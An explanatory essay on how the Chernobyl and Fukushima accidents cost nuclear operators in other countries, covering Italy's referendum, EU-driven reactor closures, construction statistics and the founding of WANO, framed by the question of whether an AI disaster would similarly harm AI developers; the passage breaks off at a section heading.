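# How the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents hit nuclear operators in other countries, and whether an AI disaster would do the same to developers

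## Why an accident at one nuclear plant costs operators in other countries

A serious accident at a nuclear power plant does most of its damage near the plant, but it also costs companies that run reactors elsewhere. After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union and the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, governments in other countries closed reactors, dropped plans for new ones or ordered expensive changes to existing plants. This is an example of shared fate, in which one company's accident causes losses for other companies that use the same technology.

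Some writers on artificial intelligence expect the same thing to happen to the companies that train advanced AI models. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that these companies face risks like those of the nuclear industry: rare, catastrophic, likely to draw heavy press coverage, and damaging to the whole industry's reputation. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, uses the comparison to support compulsory insurance. The comparison rests mainly on what happened inside the United States and Japan. Whether it holds between countries depends on how nuclear losses spread from one country to another, which depends first on who has the power to close a reactor.

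### Who can close a reactor

An operator is the company that runs a nuclear plant and holds its licence. A regulator is the national authority that grants the licence, inspects the plant and can order changes or closure. Governments set out these roles in the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty adopted eight years after Chernobyl under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. The treaty requires each member state to ban running a plant without a licence, and to have a regulator that can suspend, modify or revoke one. The state must keep the regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The licence holder has prime responsibility for safety. If an old plant falls short on safety and its owner cannot upgrade it, the state should plan to shut it as soon as practically possible, though it may consider energy supply and economic effects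 when choosing the date.

The treaty gives no international body the power to close a country's reactors or to stop the country from closing them. Its preamble reaffirms that the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for nuclear safety there. Member states report to one another at review meetings, held no more than three years apart, and keep the discussion confidential. If they disagree about what the treaty means, they consult one another.

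A company may shut its own plant because it is no longer profitable, and a regulator may shut it because it is unsafe. A parliament can also end nuclear power by law for reasons unrelated to the record of any plant in the country. This last possibility is the dangerous one for an operator, because a valid licence and decades of safe operation do not protect against it.

### The two accidents

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type that used graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water to carry heat away. Slow neutrons keep the chain reaction going, and the water absorbed some of them. Steam absorbs fewer, so boiling could raise the power, which made more steam. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, a void being a steam bubble. The control rods, which absorb neutrons to stop the reaction, were also flawed. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing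 part, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water filled the channel beneath the graphite. As the rod went back in, graphite replaced that water and at first strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. On 26 April 1986 the staff were testing whether a turbine could keep cooling pumps turning as it slowed down. They had planned to begin at 700 megawatts of heat but managed only 200, and went ahead with almost all the rods withdrawn. The pumps slowed, steam built up, the rods went in, and a power surge destroyed the reactor. Fallout spread over most of mainland Europe. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the second inquiry by the agency's safety advisory group, does not settle what began the surge but concludes that inserting the rods was probably decisive.

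Fukushima Daiichi was a six-reactor plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, its three running reactors shut down automatically, as designed. Reactor fuel is radioactive and keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it still has to be cooled. The earthquake had cut off grid power, so diesel generators started up. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami wave that ran up to 14 or 15 metres came over seawalls built for 5.5 and flooded generators and switchgear. Five of the six units now had neither grid power nor backup alternating current, which engineers call a station blackout. In Units 1 and 2 the flood also knocked out the batteries, and staff could no longer read the pressure or water level in the reactors. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted, hydrogen exploded in three reactor buildings, and more than 100,000 people had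 to leave their homes. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, TEPCO's trial calculations had given flood levels similar to those of 2011, but the company was still evaluating them and had put no extra protection in place when the wave came.

### "Hostages of each other"

The idea of shared fate in nuclear power comes from the United States. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the whole American industry faced a backlash from the public and regulators. By December the country's operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades their plants but doesn't make the grades public.

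Joseph Rees's 1990s book *Hostages of Each Other* gave this shared risk its best-known name. Rees argues that an accident at the worst-run plant would count against the best-run one, so good operators could no longer treat a bad operator's habits as that company's private business. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, he describes appalling safety practice before the Three Mile Island accident and a transformation afterward, driven mainly by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

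Trout makes the same point in economic terms, describing the industry's reputation as a public good that every operator draws on and any one of them can ruin. After the Three Mile Island accident, for example, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to bring out damaging facts about both. Other nuclear companies pressed for a settlement, and the two sides abruptly settled out of court. The other companies acted because they shared the industry's fate, but they were protecting its reputation, which is different from making a plant safer.

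The American operators Rees studied shared a federal regulator, Congress and a national press. A German company and a Japanese company share none of these, and Japanese law has no power over the German company's licence. If an accident at one company's plant still causes losses for the other, it must do so in some other way.

### How the loss crosses a border

An accident at one plant affects operators in other countries most directly through voters. Few people can judge how safe their nearest reactor is, and an accident anywhere is evidence about reactors in general. Trout notes that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima fuelled successful anti-nuclear movements beyond the countries where they happened, and names Germany and Switzerland. Germany went on to close all its reactors. Chernobyl put radioactive material on European fields, but Fukushima was half a world away, so fallout cannot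 fully explain the reaction. Voters' opposition can also close plants in which nobody has found a fault.

Regulators work from more specific evidence. They study the accident, ask whether the same sequence could happen at home, and order changes that operators must make to keep their licences. These demands can be stricter abroad than in the country where the accident happened. When pressure builds up in a containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, staff may have to vent gas from it, and a filter can hold back much of the radioactivity. According to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*, European regulators began to require such filters after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, while American and Japanese regulators did not. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the filters would cost American plants $15 million to $20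 million per reactor. Japan made its utilities fit them only after unfiltered gas from three Fukushima reactors had contaminated the land around the plant.

How far such demands spread depends on what failed. Every power reactor, whatever its design, needs cooling after shutdown, so a station blackout endangers all of them. The Fukushima units had batteries for eight hours. According to the IAEA, plants can cope with a blackout for between 4 and 72 hours, depending on the plant. After March 2011, any regulator could ask how long its own plants would last and whether that was enough. By 2014, member states of the safety convention were reporting new equipment to withstand long losses of power and cooling, and new assessments of floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards.

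When reactors share a design, an accident at one affects fewer operators but hits them harder, because their reactors have the same flaw. After Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities placed restrictions on the remaining reactors of its type, the RBMK. They told the IAEA's advisory group that they had installed up to 90 extra neutron absorbers in the core, changed the fuel, made the emergency rods faster and introduced a two-key system for bypassing the protection. These were domestic orders at the time, but from 1991 the reactors were in Russia, Ukraine and Lithuania, so the flaw became an international matter.

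Outside those three countries, the accident could not hurt operators through a shared design. No other power reactor in the world combines graphite with water cooling, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, and Western nuclear professionals stressed such differences. They also took up the Soviet investigators' emphasis on human error, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA's advisory group accepted much of that account in 1986 but gave more weight to the design in 1992. Either explanation suited Western operators, who had neither the same reactor nor the same staff. The argument was sound as engineering, but it could only help with people who were willing to distinguish one kind of reactor from another.

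The last route is through investors, and it has the weakest evidence. A lender who expects voters or regulators to turn against nuclear power has reason to charge more for a loan to build a plant, and a shareholder has reason to sell, before any government acts. This is plausible, but the losses these investors expect would come through the other routes, so they should not be counted twice. Trout describes severe damage to the nuclear industry's profitability after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, but only within the country where each accident happened, which does not establish that investors valued operators abroad any less.

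### Who pays for the repair

Some invented figures show why an operator may not have good reason to be careful, even if an accident anywhere can hurt everyone.

Suppose 100 operators run one plant each, and an accident costs the plant's owner 20 billion and each of the other 99 operators 1 billion. One owner can make a repair that lowers the yearly chance of an accident at its plant by 1 in 10,000. The repair is worth 2 million a year to the owner (20 billion divided by 10,000) and 9.9 million a year to the other 99 combined. If it costs the owner 5 million a year, the industry as a whole gains 6.9 million a year, but the owner loses 3 million. An owner that considers only its own finances will therefore not make the repair.

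Now suppose all 100 operators face the same choice. Each gains 2 million a year from its own repair and 100,000 from each repair by another operator. The yearly result for one operator, in millions, is as follows.

| | The other 99 all repair | None of the others repair |
|---|---|---|
| This operator repairs | +6.9 | −3.0 |
| This operator does not repair | +9.9 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the operator is 3 million better off without the repair. If all 100 operators reason this way, they all end up with nothing, although each could have had 6.9 million. Economists call this a free-rider problem because each company hopes to enjoy the safety that the others pay for.

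The figures assume that the owner could pay for its own accident, but a company can lose no more than it has. If this one is worth 8 billion, the repair is worth only 800,000 a year to it, so it has even less reason to make the repair. Trout lists this problem, which lawyers call being judgment-proof, among the main reasons companies take too little care.

The other operators have a reason to step in. If they split the owner's shortfall of 3 million, each would pay about 30,000 a year and get 100,000 of benefit in return. But they would first have to know that the plant needs the repair, either by inspecting it or by getting an honest account from the people who run it. Then they would have to agree on who pays, when each would prefer to leave it to the other 98. Or they could press the owner to pay, if they had any leverage.

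Before 1986, Soviet nuclear plants shared safety information poorly, even within a single country. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had revealed weaknesses in the RBMK, the reactor type used at Chernobyl, but the Chernobyl staff never learned its nature or causes. In 1983, the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could speed up the reaction. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised a change to the rods, but the change did not come. The IAEA's advisory group lists poor exchange of safety information between operators among the causes of the Chernobyl accident.

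American experience also suggests that sharing the cost of an accident is not enough to make operators police one another. In 1975 Congress amended the country's nuclear liability law so that all operators would share the excess cost of a major accident, with payment due after the event. According to Trout, operators created no effective body to police one another until the Three Mile Island accident four years later. This is thin evidence, since it covers one country over four years and comes from an argument for premiums that companies pay in advance. Still, it fits the arithmetic, because sharing the cost gives other operators more reason to watch but doesn't make a repair worth more to the owner who has to carry it out.

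Shared fate therefore gives operators a reason to watch one another, but it does not by itself make each of them careful. In the United States, the federal regulator reinforced peer pressure because it could revoke a company's licence if the company ignored its peers. Trout cites Rees and Neil Gunningham, who argue that the standing threat of stricter regulation kept the system going. Operators in different countries have no common regulator, and had none when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989.

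## 1986 to 2009: what Chernobyl cost operators in other countries

Chernobyl hurt operators in other countries mostly by preventing them from building new reactors. Italy also closed its existing plants. Three Eastern European governments later shut eight Soviet-designed reactors early because the European Union (EU) made this a condition of membership. New construction slowed across much of the world after 1986, but it had already been falling for about nine years, so Chernobyl's share of the slowdown is hard to measure.

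### Italy's referendum

Italy had three working nuclear plants in April 1986, and none shared Chernobyl's design. Latina had a graphite core but cooled it with gas, Trino Vercellese used pressurised water, and Caorso used boiling water. According to Altronovecento's *Bisogno di storia* (2011), a history of the Italian programme, the three plants had a combined capacity of about 1,340 megawatts, including 850 at Caorso. Caorso had begun commercial operation only in 1981. A much larger plant was being built at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome. According to Certifico's *I referendum abrogativi del nucleare 1987*, its two 982-megawatt reactors had been under construction since July 1982.

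Environmental groups, the Greens, the Communist youth organisation and other left-wing parties organised a referendum on nuclear power in Italy. Italians voted on 8 and 9 November 1987, with a turnout of about 65 percent, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Nuclear Power No Thanks*. They answered three questions, none of which was about closing a plant. According to the campaign group WISE International, voters removed a ministerial committee's power to choose a plant site if the region had not done so in time (80.6 percent in favour). They also ended payments to towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants (79.7 percent) and stopped Enel, the state-owned electricity company, from helping to build and run nuclear plants abroad (71.8 percent).

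The government nevertheless treated the vote as a verdict on nuclear power as a whole. Ministers ended the nuclear programme, although a national energy conference had generally favoured continuing it earlier that year. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, Latina closed in December 1987 and work stopped on a new reactor at Trino. The government then had the almost finished Montalto plant converted to a conventional power station, and in July 1990 it decided to close the Caorso and Trino plants for good. Bellona, an environmental organisation, notes that the vote was meant to halt nuclear development for only five years.

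The unfinished reactors at Montalto were a bigger loss of capacity than all three working plants combined. Enel had spent years building them and never sold any nuclear electricity from them. Caorso, the most valuable of the working plants, closed with most of its expected life remaining. Because the state owned Enel, the Italian public ultimately bore these losses rather than private shareholders.

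But Italy's nuclear programme was already failing before Chernobyl. Japan's atomic research agency, JAEA (2014), describes a 1975 plan to build 20,000 megawatts at ten sites by 1985. By then Italy had less than a tenth of that, because local authorities and environmental groups had made it very hard to find sites. The ministers' power to overrule a region was meant to break this deadlock, but voters abolished it in 1987. The referendum closed three plants, not four as some accounts say. The fourth, Garigliano, had stopped in 1978 after a breakdown, and its owner gave it up in 1982 because the repair was not worth the cost.

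### Plans frozen elsewhere

Other Western European countries mostly restricted what operators could build and left working reactors alone. Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new reactors in 1990, and the Dutch government shelved plans for new plants. Poland, which was leaving communism at the time, abandoned the plant it was building. In West Germany, the opposition Social Democrats resolved in 1986 that the country should give up nuclear power. That cost operators nothing at first, but the party was leading the government in 2000 when Germany first decided on a phase-out, which meant ending nuclear power by closing reactors under law.

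Finland also halted its nuclear plans. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites Finnish surveys in which favourable views of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent just after the accident, while unfavourable ones rose from 32 to 44 percent. By 2005 Finland had reversed its decision and begun building a reactor, the first of a new European design, according to *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013).

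In Sweden, a strong public reaction to Chernobyl had little effect on operators. The country had already decided to end nuclear power by 2010, after a referendum that followed the Three Mile Island accident. Fallout from Chernobyl then landed on parts of Sweden, and in 1988 the anti-nuclear Greens entered parliament. In *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout*, Mehic (2020) compared election results with measurements of radioactive caesium in the ground in each municipality. Voters in places with more fallout were more likely to choose the Greens, even after he adjusted for local views on nuclear power before the accident. But the governing coalition did not speed up the phase-out, according to earlier research cited by Csereklyei, and about two thirds of the plants were still running at the end of 2010.

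Between countries, operators did not clearly suffer more where the fallout was heavier, although Mehic's result might suggest they would. Csereklyei found no clear relationship between how long a country's reactor construction slowed and the distance from its capital to Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant. The Kennan Institute, an American research centre, even remarks that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of it. Ukraine itself gets more than half its electricity from nuclear plants. Fallout could change votes, but how a government responded to those votes depended on other things, including how much the country needed the electricity.

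### Who kept building

France, Japan and South Korea all continued with nuclear power. France was getting 65 to 70 percent of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s, which made an exit like Italy's close to impossible. Japan and South Korea kept starting new reactors at a substantial rate while most countries did not. Csereklyei links this to energy security, since a country with little fuel of its own that cannot easily import gas or power from its neighbours has fewer alternatives to nuclear power.

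Operators in these countries could also argue that they did not run RBMKs, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl. In most Western designs, the water slows the neutrons as well as carrying heat away, so boiling weakens the reaction instead of strengthening it as it could in an RBMK.

The argument was weaker for some Western designs. Csereklyei points out that Canada's heavy-water reactors also gain some power when their coolant boils, though the effect is small and other safety measures compensate for it. But these exceptions probably mattered less than who heard the argument. Italy closed its reactors even though they differed from Chernobyl's as much as France's did. There is little sign that the engineering argument decided the outcome in either country, and the French state had far more to lose by closing its reactors than the Italian state did.

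### Closing the Soviet designs

In Eastern Europe, a reactor's design mattered a great deal. In 1992 the G7, a group of leading industrial democracies, agreed on a programme to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. The following year the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded from a study that two of these designs, the RBMK and the VVER 440/230 (an early pressurised-water reactor), were not safe enough and could not be upgraded.

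Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had eight such reactors between them, and all three wanted to join the EU. During the accession talks, they agreed to close the reactors before the end of their design lives. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Financial Assistance for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Plants* (2011) gives the planned and actual closure dates, and the last column is calculated from them.

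| Reactor | Type | Closure date by design | Actual closure | Years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 (Bulgaria) | VVER 440/230 | 2004 | 2002 | 2 |
| Kozloduy 2 (Bulgaria) | VVER 440/230 | 2005 | 2002 | 3 |
| Kozloduy 3 (Bulgaria) | VVER 440/230 | 2011 | 2006 | 5 |
| Kozloduy 4 (Bulgaria) | VVER 440/230 | 2011 | 2006 | 5 |
| Ignalina 1 (Lithuania) | RBMK | 2013 | 2004 | 9 |
| Ignalina 2 (Lithuania) | RBMK | 2017 | 2009 | 8 |
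| Bohunice V1, unit 1 (Slovakia) | VVER 440/230 | 2008 | 2006 | 2 |
| Bohunice V1, unit 2 (Slovakia) | VVER 440/230 | 2010 | 2008 | 2 |

Together the three countries gave up 36 years of operation, 17 of them from Lithuania's two reactors at Ignalina. The loss may have been larger, because owners can often run a reactor past its original design date. The Ignalina reactors closed at about 20 and 22 years old, whereas nuclear plants typically run for 30 to 40 years.

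Six of the eight reactors were VVER 440/230s, which did not have the flaw that destroyed Chernobyl. The VVER 440/230 has no graphite and belongs to the same broad family as most Western reactors. It shared with the RBMK its Soviet origin, its age and the lack of a massive steel and concrete containment around the reactor. The European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) also says that upgrading was possible in principle but would have cost too much. The EU accepted some other Soviet-designed reactors, and those next to the closed ones at Kozloduy and Bohunice stayed in operation. Their operators benefited because the EU distinguished between designs, which Italian voters had not done.

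### Why Russia kept its RBMKs

The EU had no power to close reactors in non-member countries. It could only refuse membership, which the three candidates wanted more than they wanted to run their reactors for the remaining years. Each country formally made its own decision, and the state enterprises that ran the plants had little room to resist.

Russia upgraded its RBMKs after the accident and kept them running, and eleven were still in operation when Csereklyei wrote in 2013. Besides the earlier changes to the control rods and fuel, operators now had to keep each reactor's heat output above 700 megawatts during continuous operation, far more than the Chernobyl reactor was producing when staff began their test. Csereklyei adds that the safety of these reactors still depends largely on staff acting correctly and in time.

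Lithuania and Russia both ran RBMK reactors, but Lithuania closed its reactors while Russia kept operating RBMKs, so the design alone doesn't explain the closures. Lithuania wanted to join the EU, and governments there objected to its reactors. Western governments also gave Russia money for nuclear safety, through an EU technical assistance programme called TACIS, but this aid gave them less influence than the prospect of membership gave them in Lithuania.

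Chernobyl did some harm to Russia's operators too. According to Csereklyei, Russia built no new plant for twenty years after the accident. The state protected its existing reactors far better than its plans for new ones, much as Switzerland did.

### What the EU paid

The EU recognised that the closures put an exceptional burden on the three countries and began paying towards the cost in 1999. In 2016 the auditors calculated that its support would reach 3.8 billion euros by 2020, with the largest share going to Lithuania. The money was for dismantling the reactors and for softening the effects of losing them, for example by modernising other power stations or saving energy. It did not compensate the operators for lost electricity sales.

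The auditors estimated that dismantling the three plants would cost at least 5.7 billion euros, or about twice that with the final disposal of radioactive waste. Lithuania was still 1.6 billion euros short, compared with 92 million for Slovakia and 28 million for Bulgaria. Lithuania did not expect to finish until 2038.

An operator is normally supposed to have saved the money for dismantling by the time its plant closes. If the plant closes early, the operator has fewer years of sales to save from, and the dismantling bill comes due just when the country has to pay for other sources of electricity. Outside money made the closures affordable, but the auditors concluded in 2016 that the EU programmes had not given the three countries the right incentives to dismantle the plants on time and at reasonable cost.

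### Growth before and after 1986

Referendums and moratoriums account for only part of the slowdown, because most countries that stopped building had neither. Two statistical studies try to estimate how much of the worldwide decline Chernobyl caused.

Makarin and colleagues use IAEA data on 34 countries that have built nuclear plants. They compare the average yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl. Growth fell by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on whether they adjust for national income or for each country's long-term trend. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, it fell by 0.7 to 1.2. In the rest, it fell by about 0.3 with either adjustment and did not fall without one.

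The drop is real, but this kind of comparison can't separate Chernobyl's effect from the effects of everything else that changed after 1986. The data cover 64 years for each country, so the later period includes Fukushima and the closure of old reactors because of age. Democracies also had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985 and were mostly rich countries, where growth could slow because they already had enough power stations.

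Timing is a more serious problem, because reactors take years to build. Most of those that opened in the late 1980s had been under construction since the 1970s or early 1980s. An accident in April 1986 could reduce openings straight away only by delaying these projects, stopping them or closing other reactors. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, attributes the decline to longer construction delays in democracies. But part of the fall must also reflect a shortage of orders from years before the accident.

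In the United States, which had more reactors than any other country, the number of operating reactors rose until about the time of Chernobyl and then levelled off. Makarin and colleagues treat this as part of the accident's effect, but American companies had started no new reactors since Three Mile Island in 1979 and had cancelled nearly a hundred orders. The reactors they opened in the early 1980s came from older orders, which would have run out even without the Chernobyl accident.

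### Counting construction starts

Csereklyei avoids much of this delay by counting the reactor capacity that countries began building each year. She covers 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and controls for each country's energy use and its nuclear construction in the previous year. She also tests for the effects of Three Mile Island and of the 1969 accident at the Lucens reactor in Switzerland.

An accident might affect one country for three years and another for twenty, so she used the data to estimate how long each effect lasted. For every country she ran 30,504 versions of the model, one for each combination of durations for the three accidents, and kept the version that fitted best. When she then combined the countries in a single estimate, Chernobyl had a clear negative effect on construction worldwide, while Three Mile Island and Lucens did not. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents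 on energy policy* (Csereklyei 2014), the published version of the paper, reports the same main result.

She estimates the effect at −0.82 and takes this to mean that countries would have started 82 percent more capacity without Chernobyl. But the model uses logarithms, so an estimate of x means a proportional change of eˣ − 1, and −0.82 is a fall of about 56 percent. When she adds a steady trend over time, which captures some of the decline already under way, the estimate shrinks to −0.54, or a fall of about 42 percent. Both percentages are rough, because in most years most countries started no reactors.

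The effect also varied widely between countries:

- In Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa it lasted until the data end in 2009.
- In China it ended in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005.
- In Japan there was no negative effect.
- In the United States there was none from Chernobyl, but a large one from Three Mile Island.

Csereklyei doubts that Chernobyl explains the French decline, because France already had so many reactors that it sometimes had to run them below capacity. South Korea is on the list even though it kept building, because it built less than the model predicted from its energy use. The results also call for caution because she chose the best-fitting period for each country and then tested the effect on the same data, which makes a strong result more likely. She acknowledges that some of the periods are implausible. One implies that the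 small Swiss accident of 1969 held back Chinese construction until 2004.

The method also misses some of the clearest political reactions. It finds no significant effect from Chernobyl in Italy or the Netherlands, although Italy's government ended its entire nuclear programme. The study counts construction starts, so it does not record the closure of working plants, and it leaves out reactors that companies abandoned before completion. Poland is missing from both studies because it never completed a plant. A cancelled plan can be a serious loss for an operator, but it is hard to count.

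### What was already going wrong

Reactor construction starts had been falling worldwide since 1977, two years before Three Mile Island and nine before Chernobyl. The oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 pushed up inflation and interest rates, which hurt nuclear power more than its rivals because most of a nuclear plant's cost comes before it sells any electricity. Demand also weakened, and electricity companies had too many power stations because they had expected the rapid growth of the 1960s to continue. In the United States, some nuclear projects cost ten times their budget.

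The cost explanation is persuasive, but Csereklyei found that neither inflation nor interest rates had a statistically significant effect on construction. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because she had complete figures for only two countries, the United States and South Africa.

Her data show two separate downturns. After she allows for energy use and earlier building, construction weakens around 1976 and 1977, then drops below its long-run average in 1986 and stays there. The timing of the second drop fits Chernobyl, but oil prices also collapsed at about that time, after Saudi Arabia tripled its output. Cheap fuel made reactors less attractive. Chernobyl probably made an existing slump much longer. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) likewise treats the accident as only one reason for the industry's decline.

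### Rivals who gained

An accident can also help an operator's competitors. Makarin and colleagues argue that coal, oil and gas interests used the fear after Chernobyl to turn politicians against nuclear power, and test this claim in the United States and Britain.

One study matched donations from fossil fuel companies with votes in the US Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. After the accident they became less likely to, and the change was concentrated in close votes. Fossil fuel companies also increased their donations relative to other firms by an estimated 49 percent in the decade after 1986, though that estimate is statistically weak.

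In Britain, coal miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour MPs. After Chernobyl, these MPs gave more speeches against nuclear power, while MPs sponsored by other unions did not. The miners' MPs did not speak more about health or hospitals, so a general concern for public safety is a less likely explanation. But parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters, so the speeches are not evidence that the unions changed any decision about a reactor.

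According to this evidence, an accident abroad can also hurt an operator through its competitors. The evidence does not establish how many reactors those competitors prevented, particularly in the United States, where companies had already gone years without starting new ones.

The halt in building did benefit companies that already owned reactors. Makarin and colleagues find that democracies met rising demand for electricity partly by running old reactors past their planned retirement dates, so the owners could keep selling power from them. The paper's data on incidents also show that these older reactors were more likely to have accidents.

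## 1987 to 2010: operators found the World Association of Nuclear Operators

Western operators lost plants and had to drop plans for new ones because of Chernobyl, but they had no say in how Soviet staff ran Soviet reactors and knew little about it. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to change that. Its members visited one another's plants to review them and told one another about their mishaps, nearly always in confidence. By the end of 2009 they had reviewed every commercial nuclear power plant in the world at least once. But WANO could not force a plant to act on a review, and the reviews did not cover plant design, a main cause of the Chernobyl accident.

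### From Chernobyl to the Moscow meeting

Ingemar Engkvist, a later chief executive of WANO, recalls in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* that other countries had practically no oversight of Soviet plants before the Chernobyl accident. He says the accident convinced the industry that no plant could be left to work alone, though he does not blame the Soviet plants' isolation for it.

The first joint projects were modest. *The Outcome of the Accident*, a Western account from soon after the explosion, describes talks between the head of a Soviet delegation and Lord Marshall, chairman of the Central Electricity Generating Board, Britain's largest electricity company. They discussed a workshop on how staff interact with machines, a meeting on decontamination, and medical cooperation. The Soviet side thought the West had something to offer, and the West wanted to prevent another such accident.

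By the autumn of 1987 Soviet officials were answering questions about their nuclear programme in public. *Nuclear power performance & safety* (Bennett, Fischer and Nechaev, 1987) reports on a conference in Vienna that drew experts from about 40 countries, where Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy, and four colleagues held a press conference. Nuclear operators held their own meeting in Paris that October, and a year and a half later they had a charter ready to sign.

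Marshall and Lukonin hosted the founding meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *P.M. Briefing*, organisers said that nearly all of the 150 nuclear plant operators in 31 countries attended. Marshall told them that the world would be better off if the utilities had set up this "school" earlier, and added, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us."

The founders wanted to prevent accidents and improve the industry's public image. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that they planned to exchange information on reactor design and operation faster, build a shared database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact. WANO's short history, *Safety is everyone's business*, gives the underlying reason that Chernobyl had made it clear that an event at one plant affected every plant.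 The concern with public image later faded. Engkvist says that WANO does not campaign for nuclear power and usually keeps a very low profile.

Governments stayed in the background. A British energy minister told parliament that his department had sent nobody to the launch and that WANO was "independent of Government", according to Hansard (1989), the parliamentary record. Its members were less independent, since one of the two hosts was a Soviet minister and the other ran a company owned by the British state. Still, the association's separation from government let a plant manager admit a fault to a colleague abroad without making an official admission to a foreign government.

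### Five offices and an American model

WANO opened regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and a small coordinating centre in London. Operators dealt mainly with their regional centre, paid for WANO through subscriptions and lent it staff. By 1998 its members ran more than 430 reactors in 32 countries. Until 2011 WANO had only about 0.3 staff per reactor, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, which comes to roughly 130 people worldwide.

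One of WANO's first tasks was to arrange visits between Eastern and Western nuclear plants. Within two years, staff from every nuclear plant in the former Soviet Union had visited plants in the West, and Western staff had visited every former Soviet plant. Many plants formed lasting partnerships as a result, and by the late 1990s they were mostly organising these exchanges themselves.

WANO took many of its programmes from INPO, the American operators' safety body, as World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* notes. INPO also represents WANO in the United States, and its staff often lead WANO's review teams. In the late 1990s two former WANO governors interviewed nearly 200 members, governors and staff for an internal review, and some interviewees complained that WANO was too American. Zack Pate, WANO's chairman at the time and a former head of INPO, told Nuclear Engineering International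 that the complaint perhaps reflected WANO's reliance on INPO in its early years.

### How a peer review worked

In a peer review, staff from other operators spend a few weeks at a plant looking for weaknesses. WANO began a pilot programme in 1991, and its first team went to the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes the procedure, based on WANO's documents and conversations with its staff.

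WANO reviewed a plant only at the plant's request, and it treated the station manager as its customer. The team usually divided its work the way the plant's management did, so each visitor had a direct counterpart. A maintenance specialist, for example, worked with the plant's maintenance managers. Engkvist says a team usually has 15 to 20 people and stays for two or three weeks, though he is describing more recent practice.

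The visitors watched people at work and noted anything that fell short of the plant's or the industry's standards. They discussed each observation until they agreed on how much it mattered, grouped the observations by subject and wrote a report with findings and recommendations. They kept the plant's staff informed throughout, partly to win their trust.

The team had no written model of what a good plant looks like. Reviewers relied on their own experience, including the incidents they had seen at home. Wahlström and colleagues consider this both a strength and a weakness, because it lets a team approach a plant without preconceptions but makes it hard to define what should count as a finding. Two teams could therefore come to different conclusions about the same plant.

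The South Ukraine plant hosted WANO's 200th review in the summer of 2003. The plant had worked hard to prepare, and one of its deputy chief engineers, who had joined a review of the Balakovo plant in Russia, told his colleagues what to expect. A team from Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria, France, Pakistan, Finland and the United States stayed for two weeks. The managers had been confident about their fire protection, but the team found a lot to improve. The team also persuaded the plant that it could do more to reduce its workers' radiation doses, and praised practices in its mechanical and electrical workshops. This account comes from WANO's own magazine for its members (WANO, 2003).

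The report went to the operator and stayed confidential. If the operator did not act on it, WANO could make follow-up visits, write special reports and, as a last resort, confront the company's board.

A second visit could show that an operator had made little progress. In July 2001 British Energy, the largest electricity generator in Britain, became the first nuclear operator outside North America to invite a WANO team to review its corporate management. The team named six areas for improvement. When reviewers returned in June 2003, after the company had been through a year of serious financial trouble, they found that it was working on the right problems but had not made significant improvements. The reviewers had diagnosed the problems accurately, but the decision to get help was the company's own. After the second review, it brought in experienced nuclear operators to work alongside its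 managers.

WANO also took a long time to review every plant. It had reviewed nearly 40 percent of its members' sites by the end of 1998 and half of the world's plants by early 2000. It aimed to finish by 2005 but took until the end of 2009, even though it began requiring members to host reviews in 2006. When reviews are voluntary, managers with problems to hide have less reason to ask for one, so the plants that most needed a review may have been among the last to get it. The totals cannot confirm this because they do not show which plants were reviewed last.

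### How members reported mishaps

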